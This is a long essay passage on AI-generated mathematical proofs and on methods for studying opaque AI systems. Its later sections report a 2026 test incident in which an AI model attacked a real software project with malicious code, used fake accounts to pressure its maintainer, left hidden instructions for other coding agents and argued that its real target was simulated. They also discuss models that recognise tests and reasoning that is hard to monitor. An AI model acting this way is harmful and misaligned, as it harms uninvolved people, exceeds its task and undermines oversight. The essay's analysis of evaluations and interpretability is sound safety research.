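In under two weeks, these accounts have made part of the argument understandable, which is quick for a problem of this importance. But Rubinstein's and Holtz's versions are manageable because they leave the hardest part unproved, and the two longest are hardly easier to understand than the code. As far as anyone has reported, no mathematician can yet explain the whole proof without referring to work that only a machine has checked.

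### Machine proofs that people can read

Some proofs written by AI systems are short and clear enough for people to follow. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a certain type of formula for turning one list of numbers into another never squashes nearby points together, another formula can reverse it. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

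It probably helped that Claude only had to refute a general claim here, which takes a single counterexample, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to rule out infinitely many possible counterexamples. We should therefore be careful about attributing how easily people can read or check a proof entirely to the AI system that produced it.

Another of Alpöge's proofs with Claude shows that a bad write-up can be improved. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called the nearly 100-page paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge accepted the criticism and said he had been too excited to explain the result clearly. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the arguments.

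People write unreadable proofs as well. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked for nearly 12 years without AI on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and released it incomplete on the same day that Alpöge released his. It has more than 900 pages, and Masullo said in a statement quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* that it was not fit to submit or circulate. But he can answer questions about what he was trying to do on a particular page, while Alpöge can do this for only part of the proof he released.

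### Whether the answer is enough

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals. They said mathematicians primarily seek "conceptual understanding and insight", while the companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new ideas or properly credit earlier work.

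One of them, Maynard, told NPR that the point of the Navier-Stokes problem had been "the human understanding behind it". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* connects such views with a 1994 essay by William Thurston, another Fields medallist. Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet a quota of theorems.

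In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the biologist and mathematician Lior Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but doubts that mathematicians live up to their own ideal. He complains that the profession has not looked after its students and ideas with the care that ideal requires. He also notes that the medallists said they had been too rushed to consult more widely. His criticism of mathematicians is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for understanding.

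The proof of the Riemann hypothesis sharpened the disagreement. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof leaves it entirely unanswered. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions alongside more favourable ones.

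Alpöge gave other people a way to check the proof without trusting him. Conrad's objection would be very strong if Alpöge had instead asked them to believe an argument he couldn't defend. A more reasonable complaint is that he left other mathematicians to explain the proof.

The case for publishing is that people can use an answer before they understand it. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof removes that assumption wherever they rely on the versions it covers. *On the Distribution of Prime Factors of ⌊αn²⌋*, a November 2026 paper, is an example that uses a weaker result, the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis, which rules out zeros in only part of the region that the full hypothesis covers. The paper cites two recent proofs of it, one with a Lean certificate. Its argument depends on the theorem being true, but would be just as valid if nobody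 understood why it is true.

The number theorist Dongryul Kim had a similar experience with OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems. He said it had simplified his work and removed some technical difficulties, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. His remarks appear in Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article. According to the summary, nobody had yet verified the proof, so Kim had less reason to rely on it than users of the Riemann hypothesis have.

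Those who value the answer generally expect an explanation to follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard told journalists he was "super excited" by the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying". An explanation may not come, however. Mathematicians have simplified the proof of the four colour theorem and checked it formally, but after fifty years they still have no version that a person can verify without a computer.

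Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, raised a different worry when he compared the method to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. He said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". Difficult problems have often been useful because of what people invented while failing to solve them. Slijepčević makes the same point about the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians developed a great deal of deep theory while trying to prove it. If machines solve such problems first, people may have less reason to develop such theories.

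Tao's argument is about future problems, and the rush to explain Alpöge's proof doesn't address it. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough that many people will study its proof even if nobody pays them to. A machine proof of an obscure conjecture might get no such attention. Much depends on whether universities and journals credit people for explaining a result that a machine proved first.

The Clay Institute requires more than a correct proof. According to Business Standard, a solution has to appear in a suitable publication, stand up to at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules date from before AI and the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize.

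### Old structures, new combinations

Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures people built. Mosregtoday reports that she also thought mathematicians should obtain results, build structures and understand why the results are true.

The evidence so far supports her about the materials. The proof draws on theta lifts, elliptic curves and other parts of number theory that people had developed over many decades. In March 2026 Tao had said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who mapped the fields that the proof uses, concludes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.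 He produced the map by automatic analysis, and he stresses that he isn't a mathematician. The proof may still contain a new connection between existing areas, the other possibility Tao raised.

But people can understand every component of something without understanding how the components work together. The draughts table, which follows from rules that people wrote, is an example. Caraiani's point is a good reason to give human mathematicians credit for the proof. It also means they are more likely to be able to learn the proof, because they won't have to learn an unfamiliar language first.

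### What is beyond understanding in each case

Giving no reason is the only one of the five senses of "beyond human understanding" set out earlier that clearly doesn't apply to these proofs. AlphaGo played move 37 without any explanation, whereas every step in a formal proof comes with a reason. A patient person could open any of Alpöge's 175,187 files and check one step by hand.

We can understand why a theorem is true without knowing how anyone came to think of the proof. Nobody has explained the computation by which Claude arrived at the chain of theta lifts, or how it came to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but mathematicians were able to verify the disproof.

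The four colour proof is too long to grasp as a whole, although its concepts are simple enough for a child. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also far too long, but the rewrite showed that this was mostly due to how Claude had written it. The compact version is still too long to grasp as a whole, and nobody knows how much shorter it can get.

The Navier-Stokes manuscript is harder to classify. Specialists can read its 166 pages and presumably check any step, but they can't tell which steps matter most to the argument. So whether a reason is too long to take in depends on how its author has organised it as well as on how many steps it has. A good editor might make the manuscript understandable without shortening it.

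No one has identified a concept that one of these proofs depends on but people can't form, which would be the strongest claim that a proof is beyond human understanding. Rubinstein stated his thirteen unproved hypotheses in classical terms, which suggests that existing mathematics can at least describe the hard part of the Riemann proof.

By Michie's test, people have learned something from a machine if they can do more after being taught by it. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the new formal proof compiles but takes three outside results as axioms, and that someone still has to check that these match the published theorems. Even if they do, an extension by an AI company may only show that machines can build on the original proof. Better evidence of human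 learning would be a mathematician who studied that proof and then used its ideas to solve another problem without a machine's help.

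## How researchers study systems they cannot fully explain

Newell and Simon's lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, describes every new program as an experiment. To test an idea about intelligence, a programmer writes a program that should solve certain problems if the idea is right, then runs it. If the program fails, the programmer can usually learn why, because people design programs and can "open them up and look inside".

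People who train neural networks often build the network first and then find out what it can do. In 2022, for example, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems, and an OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Nobody had designed the model to respond to that sentence. The researchers discovered the ability through testing.

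Nguyen distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a prediction, from exploratory research, which starts with something that works and varies it to see what happens. He thinks exploratory research is more common in AI. It suits the "bottom-up" development that AI professionals described to Anthis and colleagues.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's largest conference for a ten-year-old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real contributions to metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, he said, but they also thought they could turn other metals into gold. He didn't mind alchemy in a photo-sharing service, but people were starting to use machine learning in health care and public debate, and he wanted those systems to rest on verified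 knowledge.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers so that their average and spread stay steady. Networks usually train faster with it. Its inventors said this was because later layers no longer had to keep adjusting to changes in the output of earlier ones. Rahimi complained that researchers repeated this explanation without good evidence.

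Yann LeCun replied that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers had telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought it dangerous to criticise a method because theory could not yet explain it, since this attitude had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years.

LeCun was right about the history, but Rahimi wasn't asking anyone to wait for a complete theory. He and Recht later explained that they wanted researchers to run more simple experiments. Early research on steam engines shows what such experiments can do. In the 1830s, before anyone had worked out the laws of thermodynamics, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated why boilers kept exploding. It tested a popular theory that overheated boilers turn water into explosive hydrogen, and found it was wrong.

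Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did something similar for batch normalisation in 2018. They added random noise after the rescaling, so that later layers again received unstable numbers. The network still trained about as well as before, so the inventors' explanation was probably wrong, although engineers could keep using the technique.

Nguyen still attributes progress in AI to "alchemical" experimentation. Since 2017, though, researchers have developed better ways of studying what they build. They can test a system's behaviour, examine its internal workings, or look for mathematical laws of training.

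### Studying machines as animals

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors proposed a science that would study machines roughly as biologists study animals. They borrowed four questions from the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who thought a full account of an animal's behaviour should cover its mechanism, development, function and evolution.

KataGo, the Go program that loses rings of stones, shows that the questions about development, function and evolution can have useful answers even when the question about mechanism does not. Nobody has established the mechanism of the blunder. Its development is better understood, because large rings are rare in self-play. The network's way of judging groups presumably survived training because it wins nearly all ordinary games, which addresses function. On evolution, the researchers who found the trick showed that it also worked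 against other programs based on AlphaGo Zero's methods, so related programs share the weakness.

Rahwan and his co-authors warned against treating machines too much like people or animals. They also wanted to study machines in groups and alongside people, because a trading program that behaves sensibly alone may help cause a crash when many others are trading.

In a lecture at the same conference in December 2025, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the more specific recommendation that AI researchers use psychologists' methods for studying infants and animals, which she said they had neglected. Some researchers call AI systems "alien intelligences", and Mitchell pointed out that psychologists already study minds that can't describe themselves and may work differently from ours.

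The best-known lesson from those methods concerns Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that, on one set of questions, Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 8 per cent when the questioner didn't. The horse was noticing tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

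An AI system can use cues in the same way. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly from a photographer's tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures it had learned from. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier called it a horse. Its score on more pictures from the same collection would not have revealed this.

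Experimenters can also mislead themselves when they study infants. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while another shape helped it up or pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the shape that had pushed it down. Raising this objection required looking closely at what else differed between the scenes, whether or not it settles what infants understand.

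Mitchell applied this approach to analogies such as "If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what should *ijkl* become?" A 2023 study by Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on many such problems. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar problems using an alphabet in an unfamiliar order. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply, as one would expect if they relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet many times.

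Webb's group replied that the models could understand the analogy and still fail to work out which letter comes next in an unfamiliar list, which psychologists would call a difference between competence and performance. When the group let GPT-4 write and run a program to count positions, it did about as well as people. The reply doesn't support the original claim that the models could solve such problems unaided, but it shows that researchers need to control for alternative explanations of failure as well as success.

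People who study AI systems have some advantages over zoologists. They can make a thousand copies of their subject, give each a question that differs by one word, and erase its memory between trials. They can also make field observations on a far larger scale. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), researchers who had learned that Claude models broke into real systems during tests searched about 481 million transcripts for more such incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious.

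A search like this can miss things. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it did not cover the right transcripts. More generally, behavioural evidence shows what a system does under the conditions observed. It can rule out an explanation, as it did in Pfungst's work, but several mechanisms may still fit the observations.

### Explaining a small network completely

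Interpretability researchers try to find the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour. They succeed only some of the time with a model like Claude, but they have explained some much smaller networks almost completely.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network they had trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They found that it turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with identities taught in school trigonometry, such as

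$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

Adding angles works because going all the way round a circle brings you back to the start, like going past the last hour on a clock. Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network failed when they removed the parts that represented the important angles, but did slightly better than before when they removed the rest.

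The explanation doesn't cover every network that can do the sum. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design can learn another procedure for the same task. Two networks that give identical answers may therefore need separate explanations. A large language model may contain a great many such procedures.

### Mathematical theory

Mathematics can describe what happens to many networks at once. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found a formula for how well each predicted text:

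$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

- *L* is the model's average score on the logarithmic measure used for Centaur, so lower is better.
- *N* is the number of weights in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in its training text.
- 1.69 is the estimated score of a perfect predictor, which can't reach zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next.

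DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a score of 1.99. With roughly the same amount of computation, a model a quarter of the size could be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and get a lower, and therefore better, score of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the formula's constants, but correcting them leaves the best balance between model size and training data much the same.

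The formula summarizes experimental results, much as sailors' tide tables summarized observations before Newton explained the tides. Occasionally researchers derive a useful result mathematically before testing it. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how training settings should change as a network gets wider. They found good settings for a model with 40 million weights, used the theory to transfer them to one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for its model of that size. This is confirmatory research in Nguyen's sense because it tested a prediction that could have failed.

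Neither result shows what a network has learned. Hoffmann's formula can't predict whether a model will solve analogies, and two models with the same score may have different faults. Most predictions about neural networks apply only to cases very similar to the ones that suggested them. Nguyen contrasts this with gravity, which explains both why an apple falls and why the Moon stays in orbit.

### Replaying an attack on a stranger's software

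In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows that nine of those runs involved the company's Claude Mythos 5. Both AISI and Anthropic badly wanted to explain the model's behaviour.

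In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created several fake accounts to press the person who runs the project into accepting the code. The attack failed. In its reasoning trace, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". The obvious explanation was that it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, in steps of two. Each indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet was real. Another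 program then imitated the websites' responses for up to 50 turns. The researchers ran 25 replays at each step and separately asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was outside its task. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 it did so in every replay. A lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because supplying it changed the model's answers but not its actions.

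The summary's original wording isn't a sufficient explanation either. It described real people with words like "persona" and "sim", but the researchers used neutral wording in all their replays. Those words may still have helped start the attack, because the replays began after Mythos 5 had prepared it.

The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, which Järviniemi and colleagues understandably find alarming. But the explicit prohibition stopped it most of the time, while facts about a stranger had no visible effect on whether it attacked. This suggests that the model was more sensitive to the limits of its task than to the harm it might do.

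When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he wasn't because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many real programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes, so Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task, rather than simply reasoning badly.

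Part of their evidence is that every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing that he was real had plenty of good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A better test would include some targets that really are simulated and make it inconvenient for the model to recognise this. If the model then argued badly that they were real, the convenience of that conclusion would be a much more plausible cause. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued with the task, which is better evidence because the facts hadn't changed.

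It is also unclear why the model said one thing and did another. It may have recognised the harm and gone ahead, or it may not have considered the harm until asked. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the replays with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so in many cases the question may have raised the subject for the first time. The researchers suggest that the models learned in training to recognise harm better in a conversation than during a long task, but they couldn't test this without detailed information about the training. They also had to rely heavily on reasoning traces, which may leave out what influenced a model.

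To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and two never did. Kumari (2026) reports a similar contrast in Anthropic's own replays in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. From one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, and three other models did so 0 to 13 per cent of the time. So the behaviour occurs in more than one scenario and more than one model, although it is much more common in Mythos 5.

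### When the subject may recognise the experiment

Newer Claude models did far better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But their output also mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than that of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of it is due to better training.

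Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because, in 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. An attack on someone a model takes to be imaginary is poor evidence that it would attack a real person. But Mythos 5 had also described its real target as imaginary, and the researchers still recommend taking bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation.

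OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was designed to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, since we might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Perhaps they took some of the warnings in tests to be part of a puzzle they were supposed to solve. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often a model would misbehave.

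Pfungst's method of keeping the answer from Clever Hans's questioner only partly applies to AI models, because a model has to read the test and may recognize it as one. Researchers can make their tests more realistic, although OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. They can also intervene inside the model to disrupt its recognition of the test.

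In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in tests but often remarked that it was being tested. They found patterns in the network associated with recognising tests, and when they suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They could get this useful result without explaining the whole network because they only needed to find patterns they could suppress. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case and says it influenced his thinking.

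### The dispute over interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted the equivalent of a brain scan that could find problems inside AI models directly. His main argument was that if training produced a system that hid its aims, testing its behaviour might never reveal them, because the system would behave well in tests. He thought AI might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such systems work. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of the models.

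Amodei pointed to an exercise in which one team deliberately trained a hidden flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. In the published version, three of four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. This is encouraging, but the successful teams knew there was something to find. They could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

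Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a complete explanation of this kind is probably unattainable. A large model takes up terabytes, and they doubted that anyone could compress its workings into something a person could understand. They argued that researchers should study broad patterns across a whole network, as meteorologists do with the weather. They also complained that a decade of work on the small parts of networks had produced little of practical use.

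A system may have no short description that covers every case. This is a strong argument against trying to explain everything about it, but it doesn't tell us how much we can explain, because a particular question about the system may still have a short answer. Neel Nanda made a perhaps more damaging point, that even a good interpretability method will miss some of what happens in a network, so finding no sign of deception can't establish that there is none. He still thought interpretability was worth using alongside other safeguards.

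By then his team had found that its main tool could do worse than a simpler one. Like Anthropic, the team had extracted features from language models, hoping each would correspond to an idea people could recognise. But when it used these features to detect harmful requests, an ordinary probe of the network's internal numbers did better on unfamiliar examples.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main goal. They would instead choose specific safety problems where their skills were useful and judge their methods by measurable progress on those problems. If they could solve a problem by reading a model's reasoning trace or asking the model a question, they would not need to reverse-engineer the network.

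Some researchers still want to understand networks as completely as possible. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, leaving far fewer connections to follow. They could then trace how a model matches the opening and closing quotation marks in a line of code. Such models need much more computation to reach the same ability, and nobody has built a leading commercial model this way. But the work suggests that networks may be opaque partly because they are designed to learn with less computation, not only because they learn from data.

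A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly focused on a long-term programme to understand networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason was that incidents like AISI's had created a need for investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another was that reading what a model writes might soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces were harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

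The two teams have given up complete explanation as an immediate goal, but they still want what Amodei hoped it would achieve. Longterm Wiki notes that Anthropic's target was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Doctors can detect a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell in the body works, but they know what a healthy scan looks like, and researchers have no such standard for a language model.

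Lindsey also wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected the same problem in Mythos 5, which recognised harm when answering a question but ignored it during a task. If this is common, good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, and researchers cannot test every setting. Interpretability might help by showing whether the same mechanism produces the good behaviour in both. Researchers can sometimes do this for a simple concept, such as smallness in English and French, but honesty is much harder.

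Some researchers think the work should become more like early natural history. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes, includes a 2024 note on why interpretability may need more qualitative research than is usual in machine learning. The first people to use microscopes had no theory of cells to test, so they drew what they saw, and others checked whether it was there.

### How much explanation is enough

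How much we need to explain depends on what we want to do, and a reliable regularity is often enough for prediction. Hoffmann's formula predicts how well a language model will score without explaining how the network works. But it is hard to know when a regularity will stop holding. AISI's replays give a good idea of what Mythos 5 would do in another security test like this one, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other kinds of task.

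Repairing a system requires more understanding, because someone has to know what to change. A crude explanation may be enough for a partial repair, as when an explicit prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks. But training on examples of a failure can leave its cause in place, as it did with KataGo. If KataGo's developers knew which calculation fails on a ring of stones, they could at least check whether further training had fixed it.

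Trust in a system is hard to justify because it extends to situations that nobody has tested. A company might reasonably trust a system with a good record to sort its photographs, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It would need better evidence before letting the same system act on its own for days with access to other people's computers. Evidence about the network's internal workings matters most when a system might behave well only because it has recognised a test.

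Some people object that requiring AI to be explainable asks more of it than we ask of medicine. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors are often right to rely on treatments whose results they have measured carefully, even if they don't understand how the treatments work. In his view, insisting on an explainable diagnostic system could harm patients if a system that can't be explained is more accurate.

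London's argument is convincing for a system with one well-defined job. A hospital can compare a program's readings of X-rays with what later happens to the patients, and it can keep using the version it tested. The comparison with aspirin gets weaker as the system becomes more general. Aspirin tablets all contain the same molecule, and doctors prescribe them for a limited set of complaints. A company may replace its language model several times a year, while its customers use it for thousands of purposes that no trial has tested. Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

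Companies sold the drug thalidomide from 1957 as a safe sedative, and it caused severe defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Testing had not covered the people it would harm. In 1998 American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules to prevent patients from becoming pregnant, although nobody had yet explained how it damages a foetus. Regulators could allow it because they knew who was at risk and could keep the drug away from them.

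The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compares using unexplained answers to borrowing, and calls the result "intellectual debt". Taking one unexplained drug may be reasonable, but a patient who takes ten may suffer from interactions that no trial has examined. AI systems can interact in similar ways. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to trick other AI coding assistants by leaving them hidden instructions.

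AISI no longer routinely gives models open internet access during these tests, which protects strangers whatever the reason for Mythos 5's behaviour. A business that pays for an agent to write software and deal with suppliers can't disconnect it so easily, because those jobs require it to reach other people.
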